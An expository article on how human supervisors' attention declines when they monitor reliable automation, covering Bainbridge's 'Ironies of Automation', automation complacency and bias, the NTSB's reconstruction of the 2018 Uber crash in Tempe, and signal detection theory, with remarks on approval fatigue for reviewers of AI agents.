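# Declining attention in people who supervise automated systems on probation

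## What a supervised stage asks of the person watching

Many automated systems go through a supervised stage before anyone trusts them to work alone. The system does the work while a person, the supervisor, watches and can intervene. Self-driving cars are tested with an employee in the driver's seat. Software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction, work with someone who approves or refuses the actions they propose. If the stage goes well, the developer, the customer or a regulator lets the system act without the supervisor.

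The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver on board, then without one, before it may apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 50,000 miles take 2,000 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. In the first phase, several safety drivers will share those hours of watching.

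In vehicle testing, the person watching is the test operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the duties of Uber's test operators in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a death in Tempe, Arizona. The operators had to watch the road and the driving system, keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, notice unusual events and record them on a tablet, and take control in an emergency.

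A software example is Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services. In its review mode, the agent investigates a fault and proposes a remedy, such as restarting an application that has run short of memory, and an administrator presses a button to approve or deny it. Microsoft's manual page *Run modes* advises customers to start in review mode and observe for two to four weeks. They can then let the agent act alone in the kinds of case where they consistently approve its proposals.

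The test operator must notice within seconds, without any prompt from the car, that something is wrong. The administrator has a single proposal to judge and can take as long as he likes, because the agent stops and waits for his decision.

### Protection and evidence

A supervised stage exists to prevent harm while the system is unproven and to produce evidence about whether it could run without a supervisor. Uber's list of duties covered both, with operators expected to take the wheel in an emergency and note odd events on the tablet. These duties can conflict because, as the NTSB observed, an operator working alone had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

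A person has to watch because testing beforehand has limits. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent, so someone has to judge the actions as they happen. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the probability of completing a task with *n* dependent steps as *p*ⁿ, where each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would finish a 100-step task without error about 37 per cent of the time, and independence is a generous assumption because one error often causes the next. This is why a human reviews the work, a role that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as a "reliability backstop". The same paper attributes the wide use of imperfect coding assistants to people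 reading their output before it takes effect.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax the approvals it needs. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes that a person approve every action of an agent that helps to release software until the agent's proposals have matched the approver's decisions 90 per cent of the time over 50 actions. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) uses a correction rate, which is the share of outputs in the review window that needed a human correction. A low rate counts towards promotion, and a rate above a set limit leads to demotion.

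Both measures depend on the supervisor paying attention. A reviewer who approved all 50 actions without reading them would give the agent a perfect score, and the correction rate treats an uncorrected error as a good output. The pipeline scheme partly guards against this by adding expert review and automated tests, and *The Digital Apprentice* adds a separate quality score where a validated one exists. Microsoft's advice relies on approvals alone, and consistent approval can mean either that the agent is consistently right or that the customer has stopped reading.

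Both purposes of a supervised stage, protection and evidence, depend on an attentive supervisor, but a good record makes attention harder to keep. Someone checking a system that errs once in ten cases finds errors often enough to be rewarded for checking. If the system errs once in ten thousand cases, the same person may make thousands of uneventful checks before reaching an error. As reliability rises, supervisors tend to detect a smaller share of failures in time to act. After reviewing the research, the NTSB stated as a general rule that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to grow complacent and miss a failure. The supervised stage may therefore give its weakest protection and least trustworthy evidence when the record looks best.

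### Three names for failing attention

Vigilance decrement is the decline in how well a person detects rare signals over minutes or hours of continuous watching. For example, a guard watching security screens might spot most intruders at the start of a shift but miss similar ones an hour later. It can happen without automation.

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its risks call for, so that the supervisor misses its failures or catches them late. For example, a ship's officer may stop checking the automatic plot of the ship's position against a second instrument because the two have always agreed. Some writers use the word for a state of mind. A NASA report quoted by the NTSB defines complacency as self-satisfaction that rests on an unjustified belief that all is well. The NTSB itself defines it as a drop in performance that results from inadequate monitoring.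 This definition is easier to work with because an investigator can measure where an operator looked but not how satisfied she felt.

Automation bias is accepting an automated system's output or advice instead of checking for oneself. The administrator who approves a restart because the agent proposed it, without opening the memory figures, shows this bias. If the restart was wrong, he has made an error of commission. He would make an error of omission if he ignored a fault plainly visible on his own screen because the agent had not mentioned it.

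Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. Both occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. These findings cast doubt on any plan that relies on choosing experienced supervisors and telling them to be careful. The review also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the person's attention. A test operator who must log events on a tablet has a competing task built into the job, and a telephone within reach can easily become another.

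### Within one watch, and over months

Attention can decline on two time scales, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Within a single watch, supervisors detect fewer problems as the minutes or hours pass. Over weeks or months, they learn that the system seldom fails, and they check it less from the start of each watch. Rest might restore the attention of a guard watching screens, but it would not make a ship's officer doubt his instruments, because he has come to think that checking them is less worth the trouble. An experiment that lasts one afternoon can show the decline within a watch, but it can only hint at the effect of several months without a failure.

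*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms, cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. It adds that an operator will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably "for a long period".

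### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. She starts with designers who think human operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers make errors too, and these can become a major source of operating trouble. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, which makes the operator's job an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks. The operator must mainly monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

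People are bad at monitoring for the reason Mackworth's experiments showed. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls the monitoring task impossible, even for an alert operator. The plant installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is hard to see what entitles him to reject one.

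An automatic controller can also hide a failure by correcting for a drifting variable until the drift can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously". A silent failure, by contrast, is an error with no alarm, failed test or other visible sign, so only the supervisor's own checking can catch it.

The person watching must also be able to take over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people best retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied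 on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator who only watches also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who must take over in a hurry acts on minimal information. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

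"Ironies of Automation" argues from other people's studies, and its claim that monitoring for unlikely events is "humanly impossible" goes well beyond the laboratory results. It is also somewhat at odds with the review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Bainbridge attributes missed events to too little happening, while Parasuraman and Manzey attribute them to too much else happening. Both could be true of the same person on the same shift, but which one applies affects whether giving a supervisor more to do would help.

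Her operator also held a permanent post. A supervised stage is temporary, which leaves less time for skills to decay, but the supervisor's interventions help determine whether the system still needs a supervisor. Inattention can therefore distort that decision, a risk that her control rooms did not have. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, whose intermediate steps, they say, appear faster than a person can meaningfully review them. They also say that repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop attending closely to what they approve, and that long use of the systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns the use of AI in general rather than people who are deciding whether to trust a particular agent.

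### Drivers and test operators

On the road, the people who monitor automation are drivers of Level 2 cars and paid operators of Level 4 prototypes. The levels come from SAE International, the engineering standards body, which grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 2 car can stay in its lane and keep its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road constantly. A Level 4 system does all of the driving within set limits, such as a mapped district or good weather, and nobody needs to watch. Because a prototype under test is not yet proven to do this, its operator must watch the road as constantly as a Level 2 driver. The NTSB described the system that Uber was testing in Arizona as intended to be Level 4.

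The more advanced machine thus requires the same human attention as the simpler one, so studies of ordinary Level 2 drivers are partly relevant to test operators. But a test operator has training, written rules and an employer who can check on her, which the private driver lacks. She also drives the same route repeatedly for hours, with no destination of her own.

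## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of Sunday, 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old test operator, was alone in a Volvo XC90 SUV on her second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system to the SUV, and the system was doing all the driving. At 9:58 p.m. the SUV struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue away from any crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) called this the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car, which is slightly misleading because Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the car and take over when it made a mistake.

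The crash left an unusually full record of a supervision failure. The car logged what its sensors detected and how its software responded, and an inward-facing camera filmed Vasquez. The NTSB's investigators also had the dashboard tablet's log and records from a video-streaming service, so they could compare what the car was doing with where Vasquez was looking.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected an object, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown), and then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal assigned to its class. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane was assigned the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. If the predicted path crossed the SUV's, the software changed the SUV's speed or direction.

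Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new. It also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have used a pedestrian's measured movement to predict a path across the road, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

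The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction. The car's times come from its logs, and the times for Vasquez's gaze come from video and are approximate.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | Car reaches 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg: "vehicle", not in the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her: "other", standing still | Looking down |
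| 4.2 | "Vehicle", standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | "Vehicle", travelling along the lane to the left of the SUV | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", travelling along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer round her | Looking down |
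| 1.2 | "Bicycle", in the SUV's path; too late to steer round; one-second suppression of braking begins | Looking down |
| about 1 | Suppression continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel left |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, and the system tracked her until impact. She was walking from the driver's left to right, but the software predicted that she would stay where she was or travel up the road beside the SUV, because each time it reclassified her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways.

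Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The first limit is 0.71 g, about three-quarters of the maximum braking the SUV could achieve on that road. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, Uber worried that its unfinished system would make extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that were not there. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted her when it began.

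After the one-second pause, the software applied the maximum permitted braking if that would still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of a collision. By then, the collision on Mill Avenue was unavoidable. Even without the pause, there would have been little time to brake. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left when the pause began.

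The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez moved the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, so quickly that she was probably reacting to what she had seen on looking up. The alert came too late to help, so this was effectively a silent failure. While there was still time to correct it, the operator could have caught it only by watching the road herself.

### How long an attentive operator would have had

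Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the operator, who was expected to recognise the hazard, judge that it was real and act when the software could not cope. The NTSB therefore asked what an attentive operator could have done.

Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. Investigators estimated that an operator could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. But the SUV was still in a curve at that first detection, and drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead and just entering the left through lane, which left the operator 1.9 seconds to start braking. The NTSB concluded from these figures that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect her and respond.

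The estimate looks a little harsh. Both figures seem to come from subtracting the stopping time from the time to impact, but a car that brakes evenly to a halt covers only half the distance it would at a steady speed. The SUV needed about 70 feet to stop, which it covered in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. The operator could therefore have begun full braking as late as about a second before impact, or slightly earlier to allow for the time the brakes take to engage. An operator watching the straight road would have had closer to 2.5 seconds than 1.9.

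This account assumes that the operator could have seen Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, police put an officer in dark clothes at the roadside with a bicycle, under the same lighting, and a second officer driving the SUV could see her from 637 feet away. That distance is a best case, because the driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. Herzberg appears on the forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before impact, but the footage made the road look darker than it was. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the street lights lit her path well enough for an operator to detect her.

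In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, disputes the conclusion and argues that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg. The light was low, her coat and bicycle were dark, she came from the side, and she was crossing where drivers do not expect anyone. He adds that a person who has spent hours watching a reliable car will react even more slowly. Nobody has tested unwarned drivers with a pedestrian at that spot at 45 mph, so we know that 2 to 4 seconds were available but not how many people would have reacted in time. Green's point about expectation is weaker for Uber's operators than for ordinary drivers. Vasquez and several colleagues told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the car drove itself, and Uber had trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies.

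An operator could have saved Herzberg's life without stopping the car. Volvo simulated how the XC90's standard collision warning and automatic braking would have performed, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle across 20 runs. In 17 of them the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three the impact speed fell below 10 mph. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car again either avoided the dummy or struck it at a much lower speed.

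None of this equipment was working on Mill Avenue because Uber had arranged for Volvo's systems to switch off whenever its own system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the SUV's brake unit could not prioritize between commands from two systems. These were real engineering difficulties, but Uber did not give its own system an equivalent capability. A standard XC90 would probably have braked for Herzberg, whereas the test car relied on Vasquez to brake.

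### Where Vasquez was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive, while the SUV was still in Uber's garage, the inward-facing camera filmed Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Her video streaming account played a television show continuously from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., including all 39 minutes the SUV spent on public roads before the crash.

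The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel a third of a mile. It came on the same section of Mill Avenue where she would hit Herzberg on the next lap, 23.5 minutes later. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

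Vasquez did respond when the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, a little over 19 minutes before the crash. She had control three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. She did not touch the tablet again.

She had completed this loop in autonomous mode 73 times since her training, about 820 miles in all. Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB's report does not include how often she had needed to intervene on her runs, so it is hard to know how reliable the car seemed to her by then.

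Vasquez has given a different account of what she was doing. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She told the NTSB's investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log contains no prompt or touch at that time. Green reports a later version, in which she was in contact with Uber's base for work through Slack, a messaging application. If so, Uber was the source of the distraction, which matters for its responsibility, but reading work messages would also have kept her from watching the road. The camera never filmed the phone's screen, so the conclusion that Vasquez was watching television is an inference, but the direction of her gaze, the position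 of her phone and the streaming records together are strong evidence for it.

### Uber's oversight of its operators

When Vasquez started as an operator in 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made logging simpler, and with one person in each car it could put more cars on the road. Vasquez, who had begun as a tagger, started working alone on 25 October.

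The NTSB regarded the second person as a safeguard because they provided another pair of eyes and their presence reminded the driver of her job. A colleague in the passenger seat would also have noticed that the driver was streaming a television show.

Once operators worked alone, Uber could see what they did only through the inward-facing camera. Its managers seldom looked at the recordings. The company said that they spot-checked at random, but it could not document how often, and it admitted that checks were infrequent and usually followed a reported rule violation. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had used phones against its rules. Its disciplinary scheme classed phone use at the wheel as a critical offence, for which the penalty was dismissal. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other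 nine.

Eighteen is a minimum, since managers mostly checked after someone had complained, but it shows that Vasquez was not an exception. Nobody had reported or reprimanded her, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of her. In the last quarter of 2017, Uber gave her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

The operator would have known Uber's phone policy, because the company went through it with operators in their first week of training. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the company's garage that showed a driver staring down at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". But the policy was one item in a larger booklet that operators did not sign. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

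Uber's test record gave managers little reason to worry. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle ran into the test car. The test cars struck something only twice, a bent bollard in one case and, in the other, a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. Green says that one of Uber's engineers raised a concern a few days before Herzberg's death and that the company did nothing. In a personal statement added to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attributed automation complacency to Uber as well as to Vasquez. In his view, the managers dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. Uber gave only practical reasons, the tablet and the larger number of cars, so his explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one.

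Arizona also treated the person in the car as sufficient protection. The governor's order of 1 March 2018 required companies to state in writing that certain requirements were met only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber tested with an operator aboard, so it did not have to send a statement and did not send one. Pennsylvania had no guidance of its own when Uber was testing there before the crash. About four months after the crash, it published guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator extra training. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Arizona had still changed nothing for tests with an operator inside. The board recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission to test and to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators.

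### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later the governor suspended its right to test in Arizona. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, with many changes.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One operator, who watched the road and logged events | Two; the one at the wheel only watches and intervenes |
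| Checks on attention | Camera recordings that managers seldom viewed | A camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the supervisor a report |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a compulsory break after 2 |
| Phone policy | Part of a booklet, unsigned | A separate document that each operator signs |
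| Volvo's warning and braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| Braking in an emergency | One-second suppression; no hard braking unless it would prevent the collision | No suppression; hard braking also to reduce the force of an impact |
| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 metres per second cubed | 20 metres per second cubed |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing; earlier positions lost at each change of class | Crossing is a possible goal; earlier positions kept |
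| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Safety management | Head of operations, as an added duty | A separate department under an experienced head |

Uber also rewrote its operator training, tightened its drug testing and gave every employee the right to request a halt to testing for safety reasons. The lower speed may have mattered as much as any other change. At 25 mph the SUV needs about 23 feet to stop under full braking, a third of what it needs at 44 mph, so a late reaction is much less dangerous.

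Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that the system would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun to brake in time. Uber ran this test itself, on the scenario its engineers had most reason to get right, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle new hazards. The NTSB said only that the new oversight of operators began to address the deficiencies. Uber changed so much at once that no one could tell from its later record which change helped, so evidence on whether second operators and gaze alerts work has to come from other sources.

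### The verdict and the objection to it

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (a blood test had found a high level of methamphetamine) and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

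Green finds it astonishing that the investigators named the operator's failure to watch as the probable cause after explaining at length that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine and that Uber had not dealt with the risk. They listed Uber's decisions only as contributing factors. He suspects that transport safety investigators conventionally treat whatever came last before an accident as its probable cause. But he notes that the failure of Uber's software and Herzberg's walk into the road came just as late, and the board did not call either of them the cause. Green would ask who had the most time, knowledge and means to prevent the death, and he puts Uber and Herzberg far ahead of Vasquez.

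This dispute is partly about wording. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Eleven of its 19 findings concern Uber's system, its oversight or its management of safety, and only two concern what Vasquez did or could have done. But Green is right that most readers will take "probable cause" to mean who was to blame. The sentence on probable cause also traces the crash back only to her phone use, whereas in one of the findings the NTSB explains her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

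Green also complains that complacency is a circular explanation, because investigators infer a state of mind from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. This objection applies to the definition of complacency as unjustified self-satisfaction, which he attributes to the board. It applies much less to a definition based on inadequate monitoring, because the camera recorded how much Vasquez monitored and would have done so even if nobody had died. Green also presents a passage from Landsberg's personal statement as the board's own answer. In it, Landsberg asks why anyone would behave as Vasquez did and replies that she had made the trip 73 times successfully.

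Green's two main claims are hard to reconcile. He says that Uber's arrangements made it inevitable that Vasquez would look away, and also that her looking away had no effect on the outcome. He reconciles them by supposing that someone dulled by months of uneventful driving would have missed Herzberg even with her eyes on the road. That is possible, but the evidence in the case is about where Vasquez was looking, not whether her perception was dulled. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because she put the phone in the console before the car left the garage and had to start the television show herself. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance deliberate. The 73 earlier runs may well have made the choice look safe, which is a weaker claim than Green's and easier to believe.

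### The prosecution

Prosecutors charged only the person at the wheel. Tempe is in Maricopa County, but Yavapai County's prosecutors took the case because of a possible conflict of interest. In March 2019 they found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* reported. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme, according to Fortune (2019).

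In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She faced up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street-safety advocates thought justice would not be done if only she had to answer for the death, and not her employer or the people who designed the car and the road.

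On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which newmobility.news describes as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15 reported that, under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Because the case did not reach a jury, no court heard evidence on the disputed questions of whether she was watching a show or reading work messages, and whether an attentive operator would have stopped in time.

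### What one crash can show about attention

The details of the Tempe crash make it an imperfect example of attention declining under reliable automation, though people often cite it as the standard one.

Vigilance decrement during the shift explains little of Vasquez's inattention. She had been on the road for only 39 minutes before the crash, and her longest glance away came about 15 minutes in. The show was already streaming when the SUV left the garage. The NTSB examined her sleep and working hours and found no evidence of fatigue. Vigilance decrement affects people who are still watching, but Vasquez was not watching at all for a third of the drive, and a shorter shift would not have changed that.

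A decline over months is more plausible. She had been an operator since June 2017, and the car had driven her safely around the loop 73 times, so she may well have learned to expect nothing to happen. But nobody measured her attention over that period, and without earlier video it is impossible to tell whether she watched the road closely in November and became less attentive by March, or streamed television from her first week alone. Even a full set of recordings might not reveal the cause, because she gained experience of driving alone in a reliable car during the same months that she had no colleague beside her and hardly anyone checking the camera. Any of the three could have led her to look away more.

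Vasquez might have used her phone even without automation, since many people do so in ordinary cars. But a driver steering by hand who looked down for 26.5 seconds at 45 mph would very probably have left the lane, and the fright would have discouraged her from doing it again. Uber's car stayed on course, and nothing happened on the first lap. Whether or not automation gave Vasquez the habit, it removed the frights that normally keep it in check.

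The crash also cannot show how often operators stopped watching the road. Investigators studied this drive because somebody died on it, and they knew almost nothing about where operators had been looking on the 50,000 other runs of the route. Vasquez may have been among the least attentive operators in the programme or fairly typical. Uber could have found out, since its test cars had inward-facing cameras and it could have compared operators with different lengths of service.

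## Why attention falls as failures become rare

The camera in Vasquez's car recorded where she looked but not why she looked away. Psychologists and engineers have several explanations for why people monitor reliable systems poorly. A supervisor may demand too much evidence before she believes something is wrong, tire or grow bored, turn to other tasks, or judge, sometimes correctly, that checking is not worth the trouble. These explanations imply different ways to bring her attention back, so experiments can distinguish between them, at least in principle.

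### Expecting few failures

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well an observer can perceive something from how readily she reports it. Suppose a test operator is watching for hazards that the car has overlooked. Reacting to an overlooked hazard is a hit, failing to react to one is a miss, and reacting when nothing is wrong is a false alarm. Her evidence is often ambiguous. For example, a dark shape beside the road could be a pedestrian or a shadow.

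Signal detection theory represents the evidence at each moment as a number, which tends to be higher when something is wrong. Some values can occur whether or not something is wrong, so the observer needs a threshold, called the criterion, above which she will react. Raising the criterion gives her fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence when something is wrong and the average when nothing is, measured in standard deviations. It does not depend on her criterion.

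The best criterion depends on how common failures are. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, the observer should react only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a failure as from an ordinary moment, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

and p is the share of moments at which something is wrong. The rarer failures are, the larger β becomes. The table shows the results for an ideal observer with a d′ of 3, assuming that the evidence follows a normal distribution and that a miss costs the same as a false alarm.

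| How often something is wrong | Failures caught | False alarms at ordinary moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moment in 2 | 93% | 7% |
| 1 moment in 10 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1 moment in 1,000 | 21% | 0.007% |

The observer can see equally well in all three rows. When failures are very rare, she misses four out of five of them because almost every ambiguous shape is a shadow.

Misses and false alarms are unlikely to do equal harm in a test car, though. If a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, the greater harm offsets the rarity of failures, and the ideal observer catches 93 per cent of them even when only one moment in a thousand contains one. Rarity therefore does not justify waiting for overwhelming evidence, and a test operator who does so must be giving too little weight to the harm a miss could do.

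This explains a decline if the operator starts out expecting too many failures, perhaps because she saw many in training, and then learns how rare they are. The decline can also reinforce itself. When she misses a failure that does no visible harm, it looks to her like an ordinary moment, so failures seem even rarer than they are and she raises her criterion again.

If this explanation is right, hits and false alarms should fall together while sensitivity (d′) stays the same. If hits fall but false alarms do not, the observer has become worse at perceiving failures, and a change of criterion cannot fully explain the decline. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online reference page, Parasuraman showed in 1979 that sensitivity declines during a watch only when the task places demands on memory and presents events rapidly. A change of criterion would then be the most likely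 cause in slower, simpler tasks. A supervisor who approves an agent's actions in quick succession while remembering the customer's instructions is doing the kind of task in which sensitivity declines.

Signal detection theory has two limits when applied to supervision. In typical laboratory tasks, 2 to 5 per cent of events are signals, far more than a supervisor of a good system would see. A researcher can estimate d′ from a few dozen signals but not from one failure a month. The theory also assumes that the observer takes in the evidence and then judges it, but Vasquez was looking at the console for most of the time Herzberg was in front of the car.

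### Effort and boredom

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews conclude that people who keep watch are working hard. They review experiments on different types of task, along with evidence from reported workload, brain measurements and stress. They contrast their conclusion with the traditional view that watching is easy, and that detection falls because too little stimulation lowers the watcher's arousal.

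Resource theorists hold that people have a limited supply of mental resources for processing information. A watcher must keep deciding whether each event is a signal, with no pause to recover, so the supply runs down and the watcher detects fewer signals. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that these theorists attribute the decline to a loss of specific executive resources, which people use to control what they attend to and how they respond, rather than to a general loss of willpower. If only those resources run out, switching to a different kind of work might let a watcher partly recover, whereas a general loss of willpower would mean that any tiring work spoiled the next watch.

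Other researchers see too little demand as a danger. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton cite considerable evidence that automation can significantly reduce mental workload, and argue that this is not necessarily good when the workload was already manageable. They suggest that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task. A driver with little to do would then have less capacity available if she suddenly had to take over.

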